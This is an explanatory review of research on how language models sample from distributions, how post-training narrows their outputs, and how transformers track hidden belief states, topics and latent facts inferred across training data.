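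A language model has no internal source of randomness. Chance enters only when the program samples a token, so to simulate a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time with a one-word answer, the network must give "heads" a probability of exactly 0.7. Reasoning first doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to choose a random number while reasoning. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from a simple distribution, so their main difficulty is producing the random number.

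The errors can also make answers too varied. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 68 per cent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can correct either error.

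### How post-training narrows outputs

Base models usually spread their answers more widely than the assistants built from them. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the base version of OLMo3-7B gave each digit a probability between 6 and 14 per cent, while the version trained to reason, with its reasoning switched off, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of it, collecting 1,500 random numbers between 0 and 10 from each. All four favoured 7, and their answers were about ten or more times further from uniform than the base model's. The base model also chose 7 slightly more often than any other number. People also favour 7, so the base model may have learned this regularity correctly from text, and post-training may then have exaggerated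 it.

The researchers also asked the models for sequences of ten random numbers from 0 to 10. Only about one in 650 random sequences of this kind has no repeats, yet this was the most common result for every post-trained version. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as random ones do.

Jang and colleagues measured the change for three model families, using five tasks that each stated a distribution over two or five options.

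| Model | Average error of base model | Average error after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't good samplers either. All three missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.3. Post-training improved Llama on a 70 per cent coin, reducing its error from 0.15 to 0.02. On average, though, post-training clearly increased the error, and the increase continued through successive stages. OLMo2's error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies and 0.44 after training on automatically checked answers.

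The higher error seems to come from instruction training rather than extra training in general. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, had an error of 0.17, slightly better than the base model. Jang and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and added different fractions of the weight changes from Qwen's instruction training. The error rose as they added more, from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them.

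### Why raters might cause it

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people whose preferences guide post-training. They argue that raters favour familiar wording even when two replies are equally good. Let q(y) be the base model's probability for reply y, and suppose that the reward is

r(y) = u(y) + α log q(y),

where u(y) is the reply's real quality and α measures the preference for familiar text. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty of strength β gives

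new probability ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β).

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power changes their relative probabilities. For instance, with α/β = 4, two equally good replies with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 end up at 0.986 and 0.014. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would have the same effect.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct and checked whether the more probable reply got a higher helpfulness score. On average it did, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model they used to compute the probabilities. But a clearer reply may be both more probable and more useful than an equally correct one, in which case raters are right to prefer it.

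A small poetry contest by West and Potts also suggests that raters don't reward unusual text. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem that the judges ranked most original, but it never wrote the one they ranked most pleasant. The judges' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

Raters' preferences can't explain all of the narrowing, because much of it happens before developers train models on them. OLMo2's error had already risen after training on example replies. In Zhang and colleagues' test of poems, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 per cent on a measure of diversity based on differences in meaning. The score fell to 21 per cent after training on example replies and to 11 per cent after preference training.

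### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of a single joke, and picks one from the list. A model that always gives its most likely reply would still give the same list each time, but a typical list contains several different jokes. For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. On the poem test above, it kept diversity at about 30 per cent after preference training.

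Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state kept giving California and Texas. They then counted how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public training corpus, and compared those shares with the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote down for all 50 states. The KL divergence averaged only 0.12 over ten attempts, so the written list roughly reproduced how often web text mentions each state, while the single answers did not.

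This is evidence for the second of the four explanations, that the model learned a regularity but doesn't express it under the usual prompt. However, RedPajama is a stand-in for Claude's training data, which isn't public. Anyone who knows the states' populations could also write down a similar distribution without having learned the frequencies. A stronger test would use an open model trained on a known corpus, and names whose frequency in that corpus differs from their real-world importance.

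It also isn't clear how much the probabilities contribute. Human judges rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | One text per request | Several texts per request | Several texts with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for several at once produced almost all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found something similar for simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 93 per cent of them, compared with 87 per cent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With Llama 8B, asking for probabilities helped slightly.

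The method depends on the model writing down good probabilities. Arabi and colleagues found that the method reduced a small Qwen model's error only from 0.59 to 0.52 on unfamiliar distributions stated in the prompt. These figures exclude the error a perfect sampler would make by chance.

### Training a model to sample

Ordinary rewards can't teach a model to vary its answers in set proportions, because each reward judges one reply and a single "heads" is neither right nor wrong. Arabi and colleagues solved this by collecting 64 answers to the same prompt and giving each answer x the reward

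2 × (target share of x − share of x among the other 63 answers).

Suppose the target is 70 per cent heads and the model gives 60 heads and 4 tails. Each "heads" gets 2 × (0.70 − 59/63), or −0.47, and each "tails" gets 2 × (0.30 − 3/63), or +0.50. Training then makes tails more likely until the shares match the target.

After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the model's probability of heads for the coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time fell from 68 to 4 per cent. On five families of distributions that were not in its training, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Training directly on the target probabilities fitted the training distributions better than the reward method did, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 10 points, while the reward method left the score almost unchanged. Poor sampling therefore results at least partly from what developers train models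 to do, and the architecture doesn't prevent improvement.

### Guessing the next word of a sentence

Psychologists measure how predictable a word is by asking many people to continue a sentence. The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared these shares with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of base models trained on the Pile, using 3,085 unfinished sentences with at least 100 human responses each.

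The models gave people's guesses too little probability. The model that matched people best, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people chose. Splitting words into tokens doesn't explain the shortfall, because Jacobs and Grobol used the probability of only the first token of each word, which can't be lower than the probability of the whole word. Post-training doesn't explain it either, because these models had no post-training.

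They also built a 5-gram model from Wikipedia. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two sources put the words in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| | People | Pythia | 5-gram counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.38 | | |
| 5-gram counts | 0.18 | 0.48 | |
| Single-word counts | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The 5-gram counts predicted people's guesses much worse than the network did. As Pythia models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their correlation with the 5-gram counts fell from 0.57 to 0.44, while their match with people generally improved. The larger models evidently benefit from a regularity that short phrase counts mostly miss, such as which words fit the meaning of a sentence.

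The missing probability doesn't necessarily mean that Pythia failed to learn the Pile. In one test sentence, a man who hated bees feared encountering a ____, and people suggested "hive", "swarm" and "bee". The 160-million-parameter model also ranked "new" among its top five words. That is reasonable in running text, where another word can follow, but unlikely from someone trying to finish the sentence. This difference isn't the whole explanation, because the model still mostly underestimated the words people had given when Jacobs and Grobol rescaled its probabilities to cover only those words.

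People's guesses also differ from the frequencies of words in text. Jacobs and Grobol cite a 2011 study in which people favoured common words and words related to the earlier part of the sentence more than 5-gram estimates did. A perfect model of the Pile might therefore still differ from their guesses. Testing whether Pythia failed to learn something in the Pile would require finding many sentences there with the same opening and counting the words that follow, but the test sentences are unlikely to occur there at all.

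### Simulated survey respondents

The same problem is more serious for opinion surveys, because the training corpus doesn't represent the surveyed population. Some people write far more than others, many never write about the subject of the survey, and the corpus may include decades of older text. A model could reproduce every opinion at exactly its frequency in the corpus and still not match the survey results, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that the model lost structure from its training data.

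Jang and colleagues tested the usual method of simulation on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five possible answers. They wrote 100 short descriptions of people by race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and had GPT-4o answer every question once as each person. The combined answers differed from the real ones by an average error of 0.46. The error fell to 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of answers in the whole population, in a single call per question. The estimate was still more accurate than the simulation when the descriptions came from people who had answered the question in the survey.

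To measure variation, the researchers asked GPT-4o some questions 50 times for the same described person. In 57 per cent of cases it gave the same answer every time. The average entropy of its answers was 9 per cent of the entropy of five equally common answers. Each description fits thousands of people who disagree with one another, so a single repeated answer can't represent them, even though one real person might be this consistent.

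An error of 0.22 can be worse than that of a simple guess made without a language model. If the real answers to a question split 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 per cent, predicting 20 per cent for every answer would give an error of 0.15. Last year's results, where they exist, would be a harder baseline to beat. Halving the error is still a considerable improvement over simulating people one by one, and here the model wasn't copying the distribution from its prompt.

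Differences between groups matter as well as the overall spread. Among the earlier studies that Jang and colleagues review, one found that variation between simulated groups collapsed, and another that simulated answers leaned towards the views of particular groups. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models could describe a demographic group's opinions more accurately than they could simulate its members' answers. Its results also suggest that a model's answer probabilities understate how much information it has captured about the group. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite evidence that instruction training helps models predict views that most people share but makes them worse at representing disagreement.

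Small changes in method can make simulated respondents more useful. Jang and colleagues reduced the error of the person-by-person method by 21 per cent, at no extra cost, by varying the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call. This probably works by pushing the model towards different fixed answers, so the added variety needn't reflect real differences between people.

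Training on human responses is a more direct approach. Arabi and colleagues trained their small Qwen model on prompts that stated how people in various countries had answered opinion questions, and on prompts about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The model's error fell by 80 to 92 per cent on new prompts of both kinds. It also fell by 61 to 72 per cent on a task that was not in its training, with prompts that stated the book preferences of demographic groups.

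A harder version left out the stated percentages, so the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the contents of the urn. Error on this version fell by 56 to 69 per cent. Some of that drop could come from the model spreading its answers more evenly in general, rather than using more information about each country. The trained model was closer to the target distributions than the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, which is about five times larger, but training lowered its MMLU score by two points.

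Models can also simulate how people behave in conversation. Zhang and colleagues used real dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the replies in 739 dialogues and tested it on 200 others, alongside larger models without this training. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the fine-tuned model's distribution of donations, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer than the fine-tuned model to the median donation. Verbalized sampling also made the simulated people resist persuasion and change their minds more realistically than direct prompting did, although their language was still more complex than the human participants'.

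## Hidden variables that internal states track and the next word does not show

Information that does not affect a model's next-word probabilities may still be needed to predict a later word. For example, a three-symbol sequence might begin with A or B at random, continue with a fair coin toss, and end by repeating the first symbol, as in "A heads A" or "B heads B". Heads and tails are equally likely after either letter, so a perfect model's probabilities for the second symbol do not reveal which letter came first. But the third symbol depends on that letter, and a model that had not retained it could do no better than give A and B equal probability, for a loss of 0.69 nats on that symbol instead of zero.

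A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, passes only a single state forward, so it must keep the letter in that state through the coin toss. A transformer can instead use attention to read the vectors it computed at the first position. Attention reads only the vectors that enter each layer, never the final layer's output, which is used only to predict the next symbol. A transformer could therefore drop the letter from its final layer's output while predicting the coin toss and still predict the third symbol correctly.

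### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Counting trigrams would be enough to learn this small language perfectly. Counting becomes harder when the information a model has to carry is not written in the text. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves between unobserved states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows these rules gives to the hidden states after reading the symbols so far.

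Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Call its hidden states Zero, One and Random, after what the process emits next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. When a symbol x arrives, the new belief in state j is

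b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x),

where b(i) is the old belief in state i, P(x, j | i) is the probability that state i emits x and moves to j, and P(x) is the total that makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

Suppose the first symbol is a 1. Zero can't have emitted it. One always emits a 1 and then moves to Random, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Random emits a 1 half the time and then moves to Zero, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 in Random and 1/3 in Zero. Repeating the calculation for two symbols gives the last two rows of this table:

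| Symbols so far | Zero | One | Random | Next symbol is 0 | The one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The probabilities for the next symbol are the same in all three rows, but the probabilities for the symbol after it differ. A model that kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol would merge the three rows and predict worse one step later. Training scores the model's predictions at every position, so it rewards the model for keeping the rows distinct.

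Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, states formally that a summary can be sufficient for predicting the next token but not the tokens after it. Hong also proves that a perfect next-token predictor can have a component in its internal state that its output layer does not use, so even perfect predictions don't determine what else the state contains.

### Looking for beliefs inside a transformer

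When a process has three hidden states, a belief about which state it is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from the final layer's 64 numbers, and the plotted predictions reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and plotted its predictions for the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

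In that process, however, beliefs that are far apart also give different next-symbol probabilities. A better test is a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Those distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the distances between the next-bit predictions much less closely (0.31).

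Shai and colleagues found this structure in the internal states of all the layers combined, but not in any single layer. The final layer represented it poorly, as one would expect if that layer is used only for the next prediction. A regression on all layers has several times as many inputs as a regression on one, so it is a more lenient test. The experiments did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear probe could miss beliefs that a network tracks.

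### From toy processes to text

These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Later work tried to explain the mechanism and find similar structure in more realistic models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposed that attention performs a restricted form of belief updating.

Language has too many hidden states for a network to store a separate probability for each. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, describes a follow-up by Shai and colleagues that suggests an alternative. When several independent hidden Markov models jointly generated the data, the transformer represented a separate probability distribution over the states of each, in nearly perpendicular directions. Ten variables with three values each have 59,049 joint states, but ten separate distributions need only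 20 numbers.

Jerpelea then tested belief tracking in text closer to ordinary writing. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated directions to its internal states at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one switched to one of its two neighbours at 5 per cent of tokens. The documents never mentioned the active direction, which could affect only the choice of words. Jerpelea trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents, then used a linear probe to estimate the belief about which direction was active.

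The probe's most likely direction was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. An ideal observer who knew the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities was correct 76.2 per cent of the time. The probe's estimates matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. For a control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, the R² was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising how each direction affects the words, and only 0.08 of the R² comes from learning which direction tends to follow which. The two models did equally well before the first switch in each document, where knowing the order can't help.

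The model had nevertheless learned something about the order. Jerpelea averaged the model's internal states for each direction, using only text before the first switch, and checked whether the eight averages formed a circle. The true arrangement fitted best of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring. It did not stand out in the two control models.

Results for existing language models are more tentative. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that might form a belief state. Of 13 candidates, only one passed both a test of prediction and a test of whether changing the state changed the output.

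In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 existing language models long sequences from 75 hidden Markov models with four states each. Without further training, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences grew. No single known algorithm matched their behaviour throughout. Some of the relevant information was readable in early layers, but later computation did not use it.

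Good predictions don't prove that a model tracks beliefs either. Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process in which older symbols soon stop mattering for prediction. The model attended mostly to recent symbols, and its output weights closely matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. A short window was enough to predict well, much as it is for an n-gram model.

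### Where recurrent networks do better

Transformers have more trouble when the distant past matters. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, compared transformers of one to seven layers with a single-layer recurrent network, training each on five million 120-step sequences from each of several processes. The recurrent network learned faster and was at least as accurate on every process. Even shallow transformers could learn processes in which the past soon stops mattering. On most of the others, each added layer roughly doubled the sequence length a transformer could handle.

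Every transformer failed on one process, even with short sequences, while the recurrent network succeeded at the full length. Each visible symbol in this process is a random instruction that moves a hidden state to a new position. Occasionally a marker appears, and the next symbol gives the hidden state's current position. Because the instructions are unpredictable, a model can lower its loss only on the symbols that follow markers, and doing so requires tracking the instructions up to that point. The process is similar to the coin-toss example, but with a much longer wait and many more changes to track.

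The difficulty resembles that of parity and the pattern of threes, where partial progress barely improves predictions. When Hu and colleagues trained transformers on the correct belief at every step, the models learned to track the hidden state, although long sequences still required more layers. Running totals helped in the same way in *Ceiling of a Task*. A text corpus has no such labels, so belief states are most likely to form where the hidden variable affects many of the words that follow.

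### Sufficient statistics and topics

A belief state is one example of a predictive sufficient statistic, the term Zhang and colleagues use in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* for a summary of a sequence that is enough to predict what comes next. For a hidden Markov model, the probabilities of the next hidden state are such a statistic. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with four hidden states and 64 symbols, and a linear probe recovered these probabilities with 91 per cent accuracy.

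After the transformer read one more symbol, probes for the same, now outdated belief were only 67 per cent accurate, though this varied widely between runs. Probes for the updated belief reached 86 per cent. The transformer's internal state apparently held mainly what it needed for the next prediction. But with 64 symbols and only four hidden states, an ideal observer's next-symbol probabilities nearly always determine the belief, so someone who knew the process could work out the belief from them. This experiment therefore isn't evidence that the internal state holds information missing from the probabilities.

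In another test, the data were points scattered evenly inside one of 784 possible rectangles. The sufficient summary is a probability for each rectangle. A linear probe identified the rectangle with 87 per cent accuracy after 20 points and 99.5 per cent after 50. When the rectangles had uneven widths, which made them harder to tell apart, accuracy fell to 66 and 88.5 per cent.

A document's topic is a hidden variable of this kind. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, base their argument on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If reordering the words of a sequence never changes its probability, the words behave as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity θ and then drawn each word independently given θ. The prediction for the next word is then

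p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | words so far) dθ.

A perfect predictor must in effect infer θ, as it must with the coin's bias. Word order matters in real sentences, but it matters much less for working out what a document is about.

They tested this on 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words, each a mixture of five topics. They compared the results with those of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a classical topic model that treats a document as an unordered collection of words and infers its mixture of topics. The table shows how often each method identified a document's main topic.

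| Topic mixtures | LDA | Transformer with probe | Word vectors with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often dominated by one topic | 87.0% | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| More even | 82.6% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| Most even | 79.6% | 70.5% | 79.4% |

LDA did best, as expected, because an LDA model had generated the documents. The transformer lost some of the structure that LDA recovered, and it lost more as the mixtures became harder to separate. The word vectors in the last column had no language-model training and learned only to predict topics. Their success suggests that the probe may have learned the topics itself instead of reading them from the transformer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers, each on documents from a different set of topics, and tested probes on every combination of transformer and topic set. The probes worked well only when the documents came from the same topics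 as the transformer's training data, so the transformers themselves had learned something about those topics.

Real text has no known true topics, so the probes had to predict the main topic that LDA assigned from a list of 20. On Wikipedia articles, probes agreed with LDA 87 per cent of the time using GPT-2 and 58 per cent using an untrained copy of it. On newsgroup posts, the figures were 61 and 27 per cent. The untrained copy is a far better baseline than the 5 per cent expected from random guessing. Llama 2, which has more than 50 times as many parameters, scored within about a percentage point of GPT-2 on both datasets. Since LDA supplied the answers, this test can't show which method identifies topics better, and some of the disagreements may be LDA's mistakes.

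Unlike the letter in the opening example, topic affects the probabilities of most words. A single generated word gives little information about the topic, but the full set of next-word probabilities, or a few paragraphs of output, gives much more.

### When a model has information but cannot yet express it

Sometimes information does bear on the next word, but the model still fails to use it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Read Out* using Pythia models, whose developers released many intermediate versions from training. To correctly predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model needs the information that the subject is plural.

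The last step of a language model multiplies its final internal state h by a matrix called the readout. Each token has a row w in this matrix, and its score is the dot product h · w. The choice between "are" and "is" therefore depends only on the dot product of h with the difference between their rows. The state may separate singular from plural subjects along some other direction, in which case a probe can find the distinction but the scores don't use it.

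He and colleagues call information available if a linear probe can read it from the final state, and natively expressed if the model's own readout scores the right answer above one wrong alternative. Guessing gives 50 per cent on both measures. This table compares them at step 512 of 143,000, less than half a per cent of the way through training:

| Model and sentence type | Probe before training | Probe at step 512 | Model's choice at step 512 | Model's choice at step 2,000 | Model's choice at the end |
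|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |

The untrained models' low scores show that the probes found something the models had learned. But a score of 50 per cent doesn't prove that the next-word probabilities contained no information about number. Half the subjects were singular, so a model that always preferred "is" would score 50 per cent, even if it gave "are" a higher probability after plural subjects than after singular ones. The model that scored 22 per cent in the last row must be distinguishing many of the sentences, because reversing its choices would make it right 78 per cent of the time. Some of the information that seemed to be missing may therefore have been in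 the probabilities, in a form that a choice between two verbs doesn't reveal.

The gaps for the first two sentence types closed with training, but the gap for the third remained, as a probe could still read the subject's number perfectly from Pythia-1B at the end. In the larger model, the final gap was smaller for sentences such as "The author that the senators admire" than for sentences such as "The author that admires the senators". Both types had the same verb options, so those options can't fully explain the errors.

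Number comparison also showed a large gap between the model's answers and probes of its internal states. The fully trained Pythia-6.9B chose correctly 63 per cent of the time when asked which of two numbers was greater, and 45 per cent when asked which was smaller, while probes were right almost every time. These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because probes scored 86 per cent on both questions before the model had any training. A probe can learn roughly how large each number is from its token and make the comparison itself.

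He and colleagues tested whether the readout was limiting the models by combining the internal states from one point in training with the readout from another. Replacing the readout was not enough on the "keys" sentences at step 512, where no intermediate readout did better than chance. It sometimes improved general prediction. On text in nine languages, combining Pythia-1B's readout from step 1,000 with its states from step 256 reduced the loss by 1.5 nats. But only 2 per cent of that text was English, and on the English part the same swap increased the loss by 0.7 nats.

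They also trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The task was to predict how common the next token would be. When the readout learned faster, the model's own predictions caught up with the probe sooner. Early in training, the model with the fastest-learning readout had a loss 1.2 nats below the standard model's, but by the end all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of one another.

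Much of the early gap in outputs between the leading model and the others came from how soon each could express what it had learned, so judging by outputs would have underestimated what the others had learned. Researchers can make the same mistake when they date the appearance of an ability or forecast a large model's abilities from small or briefly trained ones. Relying on probes alone risks the opposite mistake, because a model may never use what a probe can read. He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own answers alongside a probe, the same probe's score before training, and the results of swapping readouts. Even the model's own answers depend on the test. On the "author that admires" sentences, the finished Pythia-6.9B preferred the correct verb to the wrong one 75 per cent of the time, but the correct verb was never its most probable next token, so greedy decoding would never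 have produced it.

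## Facts and maps spread over many training examples

A reader can often work out a document's topic from that document alone, but some facts can be inferred only from many documents together. For example, one statement of an unnamed city's distance from Sydney doesn't identify the city, but a few hundred statements of its distance from other cities do. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models make this kind of inference during training.

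They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about five places with random labels such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled place and another place, almost always a known city at least 2,000 km away. The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but none of the statements included this information. They added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded the results to prevent the model from matching them to distances it had memorised.

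When the models were then asked which city a label stood for, they gave the right name 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They also gave the right local dish out of five a probability of 57 per cent, even when the other dishes came from nearby countries. GPT-4 did better on both kinds of question.

As a control, the researchers measured how often the models answered "Paris" when asked about one of the other labels. They also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 without letting it write out its reasoning, and it did no better than the baselines. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than recalling individual statements when asked.

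A simple estimator for this problem is least squares, which finds the point x that minimises

Σ (reported distance to city i − distance from x to city i)².

On a globe, exact distances to two known cities usually leave two possible points, and a third distance shows which is correct. Here the random errors and rounding have a standard deviation of about 120 km. With 500 known cities spread evenly in all directions, a least-squares estimate would typically be about 11 km from the true position. By comparison, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models were off by an average of 283 km when they predicted distances to new far-away cities.

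Least squares produces only a latitude and longitude, so someone would still need an atlas to identify the city as Paris and a cookbook to find the local food. The model connected the distances to what it had already learned about Paris without anyone programming that step. It had some help, because every prompt stated that the labels stood for cities.

Existing knowledge can also lead models to the wrong answer. In earlier trials where the unnamed city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The two cities are about 350 km apart, so a least-squares fit to the distances would easily distinguish them. Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities to avoid this problem, so the 56 per cent success rate probably doesn't apply to cities in general.

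### Coins and functions

In another task, each training example was a short piece of Python code that tossed a coin with a meaningless name and printed the result. Every training run had four coins with 1,500 tosses each. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails, with the favoured side coming up either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The researchers set these proportions directly, so counting heads in the training data gives each coin's exact bias.

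The models exaggerated the coins' bias. They behaved as if the 70 per cent coin landed on its favoured side about 82 per cent of the time, and the 80 per cent coin about 97 per cent. When asked whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100 tosses, every model preferred 80. For the 70 per cent coin, that answer does not match the training data, but it is close to how the models behaved.

But models trained on the 80 per cent coins gave that answer a higher probability than the others did. This difference was enough to identify which coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The probabilities therefore contained information about the bias that was missing from the preferred answer. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration could come from post-training or from an undisclosed part of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

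They also trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random names. It could then write correct definitions for most of the simplest ones and, in a separate run, for some with unusual constants, such as x + 883. Its success was erratic. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The training examples were enough to identify the functions, since two examples determine a straight line and a search through short formulas would find the others.

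The model could also work out inputs from outputs, though it had only seen inputs followed by outputs. This is consistent with the reversal curse, because the model had already learned how to undo addition, whereas no rule gives the composer of an invented piece of music.

In the hardest task, the functions had no names. Two of five possible functions generated the data, and GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when asked to pick the two functions from a list, it did poorly, though better than the baseline.

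### Later experiments on inference in training

Nobody seems to have repeated these tasks on newer models. Follow-up work has mostly tested what models infer about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose risky options then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews two similar results from the same group. Models trained on insecure code said their code was insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century bird names behaved in other ways as if it came from that century. The bird examples don't need to mention a date, because old names occur mostly in old texts and so are evidence of the period.

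Models can also learn which sources are reliable. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learn more from a source if other training examples are consistent with its claims. Someone could also estimate each source's reliability by counting how often it was right.

All these experiments used concentrated sets of examples. In an ordinary corpus, the clues to a hidden fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues think this could make the fact harder to infer, but that the greater variety of text might help.

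### A street map from taxi routes

A city's street map consists of thousands of facts that have to fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers could learn Manhattan's street map from routes between places there. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections between them.

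A program that saw every intersection along each route could reconstruct the map by listing the moves. The text names only the two ends of each route, so the program would also have to infer the intersections in between. A route with a single move gives one connection directly, and a longer route that follows known streets until its last move gives another.

Nearly all the turns that the trained models ranked first were legal, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 disks high. A model that ignored the board and chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

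Their main test therefore checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike:

1. Choose an intersection and a destination, and find two different routes to that intersection.
2. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route, allowing only turns with a probability above 1 per cent.
3. Check whether the model also gives every one of those turns more than 1 per cent after the second route. A single failure means that the pair fails.

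They also tested how models coped with detours, by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one.

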